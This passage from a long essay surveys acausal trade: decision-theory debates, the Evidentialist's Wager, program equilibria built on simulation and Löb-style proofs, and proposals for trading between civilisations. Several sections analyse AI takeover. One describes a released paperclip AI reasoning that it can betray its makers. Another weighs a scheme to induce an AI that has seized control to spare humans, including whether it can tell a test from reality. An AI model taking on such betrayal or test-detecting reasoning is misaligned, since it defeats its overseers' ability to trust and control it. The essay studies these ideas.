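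Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, objects that the theory asks agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods. A function's outputs are mathematical facts, so if an agent's function outputs "give", supposing that it outputs "keep" is like supposing that 7 is not prime. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the agent could derive both that her partner keeps and that her partner gives. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who keeps, which is false but possible.

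MacAskill's objection concerns which objects run which algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that behaves just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" there, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which description is right. And if an object runs an algorithm whenever its physical states can be matched to the algorithm's states in some way, far too many things will count as running an agent's algorithm. Part of the American economy might happen to match it, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with her decision.

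A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay that restates these criticisms, has a good answer to the calculator example. The two machines are linked in the relevant sense because knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other displays. Similarly, suppose two twins are written in programming languages that differ only in having capital and small letters swapped. Each twin can prove that the swap changes nothing, and so can infer that if it cooperates, the other does too, without having to decide whether they are "really" the same program.

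Demski replies more broadly that causal theorists also need an account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and that they too take the relevant structure as given. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations occur in a brain already needs facts about which computations a physical process is running. He concedes that FDT's problem is serious but doubts that any rival can avoid it. *Pragmatic FDT, and Predictors as Game Theory* (2026), a reply by a published decision theorist, also accepts that FDT is underdefined and proposes to build well-defined variants of it.

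These replies work best for copies and straightforward translations, but a partner in another galaxy would be somewhat similar at most. *Not Even Wrong* raises this problem. If my function had a different output, would my brother's? If a language model's did, would that of a slightly different version? A natural answer is to ask how likely the other's choice is, given mine, but this turns FDT into a form of EDT and makes correlations like the lesion's count again. MacAskill raises a related difficulty, in which a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anyone's algorithm, so a follower of FDT would apparently take both boxes. Demski is willing to accept that for some weak predictors, though he suggests that nationality could be linked to how people reason, perhaps through a story that many Scots hear as children.

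FDT clearly supports cooperation between copies, but its implications for cooperation between strangers are mostly unclear. EDT handles strangers better, since an agent can assign a probability to a stranger's choice without deciding whether the stranger runs the same algorithm as her, but she has to estimate that probability from very little evidence.

### Being a cooperator without trading

Defenders of FDT often point out that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. Suppose someone faces a blackmailer who will ruin her unless she pays $1. A follower of CDT pays, while a follower of FDT refuses and is ruined. But blackmailers who can predict her refusal will usually leave her alone, so she may do better over a lifetime. A reader objected that Schwarz's cases are impossible if the predictor is perfect and rare if it is merely good. Schwarz answered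 that he had meant fallible predictors, and that he would compare how people do in each decision problem, however they came to face it. He admitted he could not prove his test was better.

As a compromise, MacAskill suggests assessing acts and characters separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, because other people notice what sort of person you are and treat you accordingly. This makes sense of promises and friendships, but it doesn't help with partners out of causal reach, who can't notice anything about us.

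Schwarz argues that agents can also cooperate because they care about each other. If each twin minds the other's prison sentence as much as her own, staying silent is best even under CDT. In the game where an agent can give up 1 unit to create 3 for her partner, she should give whatever her partner does, provided she values her partner's units more than a third as much as her own. But this is generosity rather than trade, and someone who gives for this reason should expect nothing back.

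### Soares's tracking condition

Soares argues that some people who like FDT misunderstand it when they hope its followers will be kind to one another. Suppose someone puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, without trying to predict anything, and offers both to a follower of FDT. She takes both, because she would leave the thousand only if the million depended on her leaving it.

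Soares applies this to an imagined AI that wants only paperclips. Its makers hope for a bargain in which they release it and it leaves them half of the reachable universe. They inspect it, find much of it unintelligible, and guess that it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word. That gives them an expected quarter of the universe, which seems better than waiting for a worse AI, so they release it. Once free, the AI reasons that its makers would have released it even if it had been going to betray them, because a treacherous AI would have looked the same to them. It therefore has nothing to gain by leaving them half, and takes everything.

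The condition can be written down. Let $r_1$ be the chance that the makers release the AI if it is going to pay, and $r_0$ the chance that they release it if it is not. Paying leaves the AI with half the universe, so it should pay only if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}r_1 > r_0$$

The makers have to be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. If they are guessing, the two chances, $r_1$ and $r_0$, are equal, and the makers get nothing, however high both chances are. Asking for less makes the condition easier to meet. For a single star, a tiny difference between the chances would be enough. Soares still expects the AI to keep the star, because a superintelligence could examine the records, and perhaps the makers' brains, and become almost completely certain that they had not looked in the right place. His expectation relies on a guess about what a superintelligence can find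 out, but the algebra doesn't.

The inequality is the correlation gap from the partner's point of view. Two agents who reason alike could satisfy it without inspecting each other, because their shared reasoning makes each one's choice track the other's. Someone who sets aside galaxies on a hunch that unfamiliar aliens will repay her doesn't satisfy it, because she would have set them aside whatever the aliens were going to do. The aliens therefore have no reason to repay her.

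### Paying after learning one's position

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand, even after bad news. MacAskill argues against this with a thought experiment called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will ever learn what you did.

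A follower of FDT or UDT takes Left and burns to death. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left carried a one in $10^{24}$ chance of death, while a policy of taking Right was certain to cost $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill finds this recommendation absurd. He proposes a basic requirement that someone who knows exactly what each act will bring about should choose the act with the best outcome.

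Demski answers that complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. The case implies that almost nobody who takes Left sees a bomb, and a policy of taking Left should get credit for all the times it saves $100. MacAskill objected that judging by earlier beliefs would also make someone order an avocado sandwich after she had discovered that she preferred hummus. UDT doesn't imply this, because a policy can respond to evidence, and "order whichever you turn out to like" was the best policy even before she knew her preference. UDT therefore tells her to order hummus once she learns that she prefers it, but it still tells her to pay a bet after she learns that she lost.

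Other commenters found a version of Bomb that does pose a problem for UDT, because UDT doesn't allow for a certain kind of selfishness. In this version, the predictor's simulation of you also sees a bomb, so you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Someone who cares about her copies may take Left for the sake of the real person. A selfish person, who cares only about whoever is now looking at the box, will take Right, since she loses nothing by it if she is the simulation. She would have been glad to commit to Left before looking, but the commenters agreed that, since she didn't, it would be rational for her to take Right.

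The same question arises for a civilisation that discovers it is rich. Suppose that civilisations are equally likely to be rich or poor, and that each rich one can give up 1 unit to create 3 for a poor one. Before learning its position, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit from a rule that the rich give. After learning that it is rich, a civilisation that cares only about itself loses 1 unit by giving. It still has a reason to give if it is updateless, but not if it follows EDT or CDT.

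A civilisation that cares about certain things wherever they exist doesn't need UDT to have a reason to give after learning that it is rich. In a large world, some civilisations with its values are poor, and rich civilisations with other values could help them. If rich civilisations reason alike, its giving is evidence that those others give too. But the correlation must still hold given whatever else the civilisation has learned. If it already knew what the other rich civilisations had done, it would have no reason to give under EDT.

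### How sure one must be of the theory

Since every theory has some problems, one might doubt that anyone should rely on acausal trade at all. People argued about this in 2026 in the comments on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a short post by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson argues that if our world is a simulation, even one made for entertainment, its makers would sell information about us to others who wanted to trade acausally. The simulation would show who holds power after AGI, what they value and whether they want such trades.

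A commenter objected that nobody can be very sure acausal trade is possible, because every formal decision theory it could be derived from has serious flaws. Even if it is possible, the simulators might follow a theory that rules it out, we might have nothing they want, or arranging the trade might take too many resources.

In what appears to be his reply, Davidson concedes that he isn't very sure either. But he thinks people can be confident that acausal trade happens even if they haven't solved decision theory, just as they can know that murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He believes that EDT and UDT both support it at first sight, and that even followers of CDT could trade through simulations. Only some powerful agents need to follow one of these theories for trade to happen. Threats might make it rare, but he finds it hard to see how they would eliminate it.

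The sceptic was not persuaded. Nobody thought updatelessness worth investigating for the first half-century of decision theory, so the sceptic would not trust anyone who claimed to have surveyed the plausible theories. People are also bad at finding flaws in their favourite ideas, as the followers of Objectivism and Communism show. The sceptic added that civilisations might be tempted to take the benefits of trade without giving anything in return.

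Davidson seems right that proof is too high a standard. The comparison with murder is weak, though, because almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, while philosophers disagree about the cases on which acausal trade depends. His main argument also establishes less than a saver needs. It may well be likely that someone somewhere trades acausally, but a person deciding what to do with her own wealth has to know whether she has reason to join in, and whether those traders' choices are correlated with hers. She can't answer either question just by knowing that powerful traders who are nothing like us exist.

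### The Evidentialist's Wager

An altruist may be able to act without settling which decision theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that she should usually act as EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. The argument also applies to FDT and any other theory that takes correlations with distant agents into account. The co-authors include Oesterheld and Treutlein, whose work on cooperation in large worlds appeared in the previous section.

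Their main example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. The first box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected you to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the second. Under EDT, taking only the second saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, so taking only the second is better by 8.8 lives.

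Suppose you give EDT a 1 per cent chance of being right and CDT 99 per cent. Weighting the stakes by these chances gives 0.088 lives for taking one box against 0.99 for taking both, so you take both. But a large universe probably contains other people who reason as you do and face similar choices. Your choice is evidence about theirs, so their patients add to the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. The stakes under EDT have to grow by a factor of 11.25 to change your decision. If your taking one box makes each of these people only 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 of them are enough. For comparison, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could support $10^{16}$ future lives.

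The wager also applies to trade. Suppose that half of all agents share your values, the other half share a different set, and each agent can give up 1 unit of what it values to create 3 for the other side. If your giving makes each of $N$ agents 1 percentage point more likely to give, your values gain $0.01N$ units under EDT, minus the unit you gave up. With 1 per cent credence in EDT, giving is worthwhile once $N$ exceeds 10,000. But if more than three-quarters of agents share your values, a large $N$ is a reason to keep your unit.

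### Comparing stakes across theories

The wager assumes that someone unsure which theory is right should hedge between them. MacAskill and colleagues support this with pairs of cases. If taking an extra box can gain you only a stick of gum under CDT but can lose a million lives under EDT, most people would leave it. If the stakes are reversed, most would take it. Nobody who follows only one theory can agree with both judgements. In a study that some of the co-authors helped to run, people were also more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT.

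Hedging leads to a regress, however. Someone who is unsure how to decide should presumably also be unsure how to hedge, and then how to deal with that uncertainty, without end. One rival approach is to follow only the theory you find most likely. The paper calls the regress a major challenge and assumes that it has some solution, so its conclusion depends on hedging being right.

Another worry is that the stakes under the two theories may not be comparable. Moral philosophers face a similar problem when they ask whether breaking a promise is worse under one ethical theory than letting someone die is under another. "The Evidentialist's Wager" replies that EDT and CDT agree about what is valuable, including how much a saved life is worth. They differ only in which probabilities to use, so the stakes under both can be measured on the same scale. This is convincing for someone whose values are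 already fixed, such as an altruist who wants as many lives saved as possible. It has no force for someone who cares only about her own patients, because she gives other patients no weight.

A common scale does not automatically favour EDT, because there can be less at stake under EDT than under CDT. In the paper's example, you have an evil twin who makes the same choice as you but gives his winnings, which are half the size of yours, to a charity that undoes the work of the one you support. Under EDT, his choice cancels half of what is at stake in your decision, while under CDT it changes nothing. The stakes are $4,800 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT.

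They then argue that in a large population good and evil twins are very unlikely to balance exactly, so the stakes under EDT will be high in one direction or the other. But an imbalance gives you a reason to act only if you think it more likely to favour one side, because otherwise the expected effects cancel. The best evidence that good twins are more common is that you know of one agent with your reasoning and your values, namely yourself. This evidence is slight, but it may be enough when it applies to billions of agents.

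### Small probabilities

The wager is hard to resist in a sufficiently large universe, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. With enough correlated agents, it can favor acting on EDT even for someone who gives EDT one chance in a million of being right. MacAskill and colleagues find that in an infinite universe any credence above zero is enough, at least on one leading method of comparing infinite outcomes. The method compares larger and larger regions around the agent, and as the regions grow, the stakes keep growing under EDT but stay the same under CDT. However, this method conflicts with the very plausible principle that a world is better if someone in it is better off and nobody is worse off.

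People who defend cooperation in large worlds reply that competent philosophers accept EDT and a reasonable person should give it a substantial chance, so they are not betting on a remote possibility. They also argue that a slight chance of a link with each of a billion independent agents makes it very likely that you are linked with many of them. Similarly, if you draw thousands of balls from a box and each has one chance in a thousand of being blue, you can be almost sure of drawing some blue ones.

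Doubts about particular agents average out, but doubts about EDT itself don't. If correlation is no reason to act, it is no reason in any of the billion cases. Someone who gives EDT a 1 per cent chance and follows the wager should think it 99 per cent likely that she is giving something up for no good reason. At 40 per cent, she is taking a much more ordinary risk. The wager is most persuasive for people who already find EDT fairly plausible, and they also need the fewest correlated agents to justify following it.

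## Predicting a partner by simulation or proof

Two parties that reason differently can still trade if each can predict the other. Each does its part only if it predicts that the other will, so neither can gain by planning to cheat. Accurate prediction would therefore satisfy Soares's tracking condition even without shared reasoning.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the example of a civilisation that wants animals to live happy lives and another, which it cannot reach, that wants beautiful paperclips. If each can work out what the other will do, the animal-lovers can make some paperclips in exchange for some happy animals in the other region. They will never see those animals, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate their prediction is and how many resources it takes.

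### Simulating a partner

The obvious way to predict a partner is to simulate it in detail, but this fails if both sides do it. The animal-lovers could simulate the paperclip-lovers up to the moment of decision, and make paperclips only if the simulated civilisation looks after its animals. This would work if the paperclip-lovers decided without thinking about anyone else. But they use the same rule, so the simulated paperclip-lovers must first simulate the animal-lovers, who must simulate the paperclip-lovers, and so on. Neither civilisation ever decides, because each simulation depends on the result of another one inside it, without end.

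Computer scientists study this problem with small programs that read each other's code before playing a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest cooperative program makes no predictions and cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this is fragile, because if two communities write versions that differ in a trivial detail, the programs will defect against each other. Civilisations that have never met are very unlikely to write identical programs.

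Oesterheld had earlier found a way to stop the regress. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, his program cooperates without simulating its partner. Otherwise it simulates its partner and copies what the partner does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations runs to 19 levels on average, ending when a simulated program cooperates without running a simulation of its own. Each program above it then copies the cooperation, up to the top. In the game where each side can give up 1 unit to create 3 for the other, each gains 2 units. A partner that always keeps its unit receives a gift only 5 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.15 units on average.

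The method fails with three parties because each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there are about 600 at the tenth level. Simulating only one partner, picked at random, doesn't always help, because a program that sees its partner defect may not be able to tell whether the partner is cheating or punishing the third party for cheating.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of levels and give the programs it simulates smaller numbers. The programs need a shared source of random numbers to reach every deal that gives each party more than it could secure alone, and regions without contact may not have such a source. The programs don't need one if each party's result is the sum of what everybody contributes, as in the giving game.

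### Proving what a partner will do

Critch thinks simulation is the wrong tool, because you can reason about what a partner will conclude about you without copying its whole mind. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads its partner's code and searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof that the partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no partner can exploit it.

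Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and academics what the two programs would do, around 95 per cent guessed that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can establish that a statement would be true if the system had a proof of it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". Anyone who reads the code can see that a short enough proof of this would make it true, since both programs would find the proof and cooperate. A proof therefore exists, and the programs find it. The proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers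 to itself, roughly "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate".

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such programs into Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. A few of the outcomes still depend on open questions about how long certain proofs must be.

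The theorem can also guarantee mutual defection. A program called CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC, because the prediction of defection is now self-fulfilling. Civilisations that cooperate by default might therefore do worse, once they understand each other, than civilisations that require proof of cooperation first.

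### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to the same kind of cooperation, which Critch applied to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Let $x$ be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let $\Box x$ mean that the group can prove $x$. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets $\Box x \to x$ as a kind of trustworthiness: if the group proves that it will cooperate, it really will. Suppose that the members are disposed to cooperate once they have proved that the group is trustworthy:

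$$\Box(\Box x \to x) \to x$$

Payor's lemma is that they will then cooperate. The derivation is short:

1. $x \to (\Box x \to x)$. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because it does what trustworthiness requires.
2. $\Box x \to \Box(\Box x \to x)$. So if the group can prove that it cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy.
3. $\Box x \to x$. By assumption, the members cooperate if they can prove that the group is trustworthy. By line 2, they therefore also cooperate if they can prove that they cooperate, which means that the group is trustworthy.
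4. $\Box(\Box x \to x)$. The first three lines are a proof that the group is trustworthy, so the group can prove it.
5. $x$. By the assumption again, everyone cooperates.

Critch counts about six lines of logic in this argument, including the assumption, compared with about 18 in one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Payor explained the idea behind it as looking at what your partner is thinking, but assuming that whenever your partner checks whether you cooperate, the answer is yes. This assumption ends the loop of mutual checking after one turn.

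### Whether proof is cheaper

A program that searches for a proof by trying every possible one in alphabetical order needs exponentially more time as the proofs get longer. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, and that two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. But the programs would need to know which proof that was. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run one and see what it does. If DUPOC can't analyse its partner's code, it gives the partner nothing, even if the partner would have cooperated.

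According to *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Löb's theorem fails when reasoners have only probable beliefs about each other instead of proofs, though Payor's lemma may carry over. *Comparing Payor & Löb* adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail just because the two sides use proof systems of different strengths, even if each side considers both systems reliable.

Critch is probably right that proof takes less computation than simulation when a partner has made itself easy to understand, and a civilisation that wanted to trade would have good reason to be. However, all these programs are given their partner's code. A distant civilisation can't send us its code, so we would have to work out what it is like from general knowledge of physics, evolution and the kinds of society they produce.

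### Working out what most civilisations value

General knowledge may be enough for a civilisation that isn't looking for one particular partner. Critch argues that a civilisation should ask what distant civilisations value on the whole and produce that, so that many of them have a reason to reward it. Suppose a tonne of matter could create 3 units of value for one partner or 0.01 units for each of a thousand. The second use creates 10 units in total and requires no detailed knowledge of any of the thousand.

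Critch expects civilisations to agree on norms as well as trade goods, and to refuse certain trades to support the norms they like. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he thinks most of these norms would look familiar. His main candidates concern respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. On a cosmic scale, such a norm would require other civilisations to get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He thinks moral philosophers have long done a rough version of this reasoning by asking which norms everyone who reflected on them would support.

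Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, asked why the outcome should be a set of norms, when civilisations might instead merge all their values and pursue the result together. Dai also thought that most of the parties might be AIs that had escaped their makers' control, which would make their common values harder to guess. Critch replied that merging values is risky, since a party could exaggerate its preferences to get more, and that civilisations would need norms to decide when and how to merge. Another commenter expected the most expansionist civilisations to matter most, because they would own most of the resources.

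This last point seems important for anyone hoping to be rewarded, because a norm that nearly every civilisation shares is worth little to a trader if the few that reject it own nearly everything. Still, Critch's approach requires much less information than one-to-one trade, and a mistake about any single civilisation would hardly matter.

### An agent that may be in a simulation

One advantage of simulation over proof is that it can give even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) a reason to cooperate. Suppose she can't tell whether she is the real agent or a simulation that her partner is running to decide whether to cooperate. If she is the simulation, her partner will see her choice and respond to it. Her choice then causally affects the real world, so CDT takes that effect into account.

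In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study two agents who watch a simulation of their own game before they play it. A single simulation doesn't help, because anyone who has watched one knows that she is real and may as well keep her unit. So in their design the simulated players also watch a simulation before they choose, and so do the players inside that one. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the next simulation doesn't start. Every player should then think it 99 per cent likely that she is in a simulation, however many levels she has watched.

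Suppose both players give unless they have seen someone keep. A player who keeps gains 3 units if she is real. If she is in a simulation, the players above her see this and keep their units too, so the real players get nothing from each other. Keeping is therefore worth 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 units, and giving is worth 2. Giving is better if the chance of being in a simulation is above one third.

This works only if she cares about the real world and cannot tell which world she is in. Kovarik and colleagues think the second condition is easy to arrange for a program that receives a list of numbers and returns the size of a donation. It would be much harder if the program had to donate through a real bank account, because the simulator would need a replica of the bank. A civilisation deciding what to do with its galaxies has far more ways to check its surroundings than such a program. The method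 can also enforce unfair terms, such as a rule that one player must accept exploitation whenever the number of levels is divisible by ten.

### Rewarding AIs that spare their makers

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes to use this kind of uncertainty to influence an AI that has taken over the world. In worlds where humanity builds a superintelligence that does what people want, humans would spend a small part of their resources simulating societies that are about to build AGI. In some simulations, an AI with other aims seizes control, and the simulators watch how it treats the humans.

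To earn a reward, the AI must leave the humans unharmed and modify itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether its world is real, it can expect at most a server to run on.

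An AI that has taken over a real planet can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If $s$ is the chance that it is, and it values every planet equally, it should spare Earth when

$$10s > 1 - s$$

or when $s$ is above one eleventh. Matolcsi gives an example in which half of all civilisations keep control of their AI and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. For every real takeover there are two simulated ones, so $s$ is two thirds. An AI that follows CDT would reach the same conclusion, because in a simulation sparing the humans causes the reward.

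Matolcsi sees this as acausal trade between the worlds where humanity keeps control and the worlds where it doesn't. The survivors hand over more planets than they save, so someone with linear preferences, who wants as many happy lives as possible, would think it a bad deal. The trade appeals to people who especially don't want their friends and children to die. These people would have a use for wealth after AGI even if their other wants were satiable, though perhaps only for a small amount.

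### Soares's objections

Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough resources to do this. A 20 per cent chance of success may reflect someone's uncertainty about how hard the problem is, rather than the share of branches splitting off from the present in which humanity succeeds. If success required 75 lucky quantum events, each as likely as a coin landing heads, there would be about $4 \times 10^{22}$ failed branches for each successful one. With 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a successful branch could offer each failed branch about a twentieth of a star, even if it gave away everything.

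Matolcsi answers that the calculation shouldn't start from the present. If it started 200 years ago, or included any civilisation similar enough to ours to have the same idea, success would be much less rare. This is a good reply if the difficulty comes from how humanity has handled AI, but a weaker one if controlling a superintelligence is so hard that almost no civilisation like ours manages it.

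Soares also objects that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the simulators don't have to guess. They can give planets to whatever AI appears in the simulation and let it use them as it likes, within moral limits. Soares also suspects that the survivors would rather keep their planets for themselves. Matolcsi intends to contribute from his own share and expects that others would too. This seems the easiest objection to answer, because only a few people need to agree.

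The survivors may have to offer much more than one planet, however. Matolcsi concedes that an AI might lose time by leaving Earth habitable instead of turning it into a factory for space probes. He estimates that if other civilisations are expanding towards us, a year's delay could lose the AI up to a hundred-millionth of everything within reach, or about 200 galaxies. He thinks the survivors' offer could outweigh even this loss, but they would have to offer far more than ten planets and reward every simulated AI that complied.

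### Insurance between civilisations

The same idea can work as insurance. Before knowing whether it will keep control of its AI, each civilisation adopts a policy that if it does, it will help those that don't. Soares, who doesn't like the deal, describes it as a confederacy whose members each set aside a millionth of their resources to reward AIs that spare their makers.

A millionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20,000. If 85 per cent of the members lost control and each of the others gave that many, there would be about 3,500 galaxies for each member that lost control. If 99.9 per cent lost control, there would be about 20. The fund would be large enough unless almost all the members lost control.

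Soares's main complaint is that the deal would appeal only to a civilisation that ignores how competent it is. He compares it to a contract that becomes void if you read the small print. A competent civilisation would notice that most of the other members were likely to need rescuing. It could find better insurance closer to home, for example against a few of its own rogues launching an AI too early, because it would know much more about what that AI would want.

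A defender of the scheme replied that nobody needs to be fooled. The members could all be civilisations that seem about as competent as ours. If each had an 85 per cent chance of losing control, it would still be surprising if more than 99.9 per cent of them lost it.

The disagreement depends on how closely the civilisations' fates are linked. If civilisations fail for local reasons, such as a careless company or a badly timed war, some will survive and can compensate those that fail. If they fail because the problem is too hard for any society like ours, nearly all of them will fail together, and no insurance can compensate for that. The survivors must also be willing to give up resources after learning that they survived, just as the civilisation in the previous section must be after discovering that it is rich.

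### Too many partners to check

In the comments on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Davidson's critic points out that a large universe contains too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all. Each would have to study a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. A civilisation could then give nothing and still receive gifts from any that had never studied it. If many did this, trade might collapse.

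Davidson replies that the number of simulations grows with the number of civilisations. If each civilisation simulates a million others, on average a million others simulate it. He suggests that a civilisation should give only to those it has simulated, and only if it sees them giving to those they simulate. It could also insert its own universe into their simulations, to make sure the trade runs both ways. He isn't sure that civilisations would arrive at this arrangement.

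Suppose a civilisation can give up 1 unit and stands to receive 3, and a fraction $h$ of those 3 units comes from others that have simulated it and will give only if it does. If it keeps its unit, it saves 1 and loses $3h$, so it has a reason to give only if $h$ is above one third. If there are a trillion civilisations and each simulates a million, only one in a million has simulated any given civilisation. When everyone gives on the basis of statistics, $h$ is therefore one in a million, and a civilisation does better by keeping its unit. Under Davidson's rule $h$ is 1, so a civilisation that kept its unit would lose 3 to save 1.

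The rule fits badly with Critch's advice to make what everyone values. If the animal-lovers in a thousand regions all want more happy animals to exist, a civilisation that creates happy animals benefits all of them, including those who gave nothing. It can exclude cheats only by making things that few others want, and then it can no longer please many partners at once. Similar reasoners could still cooperate in producing widely valued things, because their choices are linked whether or not anyone checks on the others.

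Checking a partner also uses resources, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) stresses that it isn't obvious players will simulate each other at all when this is so. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that studies of mutual simulation usually assume it uses no resources. Suppose that a simulation uses 0.05 units of resources and saves 1 unit whenever it exposes a cheat. It is worth running only if at least one partner in twenty would cheat, so some cheating would probably persist. A civilisation might be able to use fewer resources by running less accurate simulations, but these would expose fewer cheats.

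### The cost of locating a partner

Davidson's sum also assumes that civilisations simulate others that actually exist. Soares thinks this is very hard. He compares it to describing how the molecules are arranged in a gas that someone once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and that has since spread out. Plausible arrangements are easy to describe, but almost none would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, a superintelligence could invent any number of believable civilisations, but very few would match one that physics actually produced.

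The resources a civilisation needs for a trade grow exponentially with the information it lacks about its partner. If it has narrowed its partner down to $2^N$ equally likely candidates and only one is real, it must divide its offer among all of them. A civilisation with a galaxy of 100 billion stars could offer each candidate about 95,000 stars if $N$ were 20, but less than a tenth of a star if $N$ were 40.

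Soares also uses this against Matolcsi's plan. He argues that an AI that took over a real planet could be nearly certain that it was real, because the simulators would have to run an astronomical number of simulations to include one like it. Matolcsi replies that the AI is no better than the simulators at telling which details are typical of real worlds. The strength of gravity on its planet or the name of its maker may surprise it, but these facts are equally surprising whether or not it is in a simulation, so they don't help it decide. The two could not agree, and were willing to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges.

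Matolcsi seems to have the better argument about a young AI, which is the only kind his plan is meant for. As long as the AI can't tell simulated worlds from real ones, it doesn't have to match any particular simulation. The objection is much stronger when a civilisation wants to help one specific partner elsewhere, because it must then know who the partner is and what the partner wants. Making things that many civilisations value would avoid most of this difficulty, but some of them would benefit without giving anything in return.

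### Probes from the same planet

In 2026, a commenter described a much more favourable case. Several factions on Earth disagree about what to do with space, so they divide it and send out probes, each with an AI that serves its faction's values. The probes travel so far apart that they can no longer affect one another. When they arrive, they turn stars into computers, at first only to work out how best to pursue their own aims.

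Each AI knows how the others were built, so it can simulate them. It may also know something about their regions from light that left those galaxies long ago. Two of the AIs might conclude that each would be better off in the other's place, perhaps because each region is rich in what the other faction needs. Each could then use its own region to do what the other wants, if its simulations show that the other will do the same.

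Most of the earlier difficulties don't arise here. Each AI knows that its partners exist and what they value, and there are few enough of them to simulate one by one. The regress remains, but before launch the factions could give their probes a common way of ending it. They could also write the whole bargain into the probes, and much of the trade would then be an ordinary agreement made on Earth. Prediction would still help with opportunities that nobody could foresee until the probes arrived, although by then the AIs might have changed a great deal and become harder to predict.

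The commenter admitted that the example is convoluted and chosen to favour acausal trade, and thought it plausible that limits on simulation would rule out trade between universes. The example is also the case where wealth held before the launch matters most directly, because a faction that owned more of space would have more to offer the others, and someone with no share in any probe would have nothing to trade.

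## How terms are set without negotiation

Two parties who are willing to cooperate still have to settle on the same deal. Suppose each holds 1 unit and can give up any part of it to create three times as much for the other. If both give everything, each ends up with 3. If one gives everything and the other gives half a unit, the first ends up with 1.5 and the second with 3.5, and both still do better than the 1 they would have without a deal. Any exchange is better for both than no deal, as long as each side gives less than three times what the other gives. Ordinary traders would haggle over which of these deals to make, but distant parties can only work out which one the other is likely to choose.

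Treutlein treats setting the terms as a bargaining problem, even though no bargaining takes place. He hopes that some solution is a focal point, meaning an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If a solution follows from a few simple principles, someone who adopts it has some evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere will adopt it too. Treutlein admits that this is a judgement about psychology and that no theorem supports it.

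### One exchange rate for everyone

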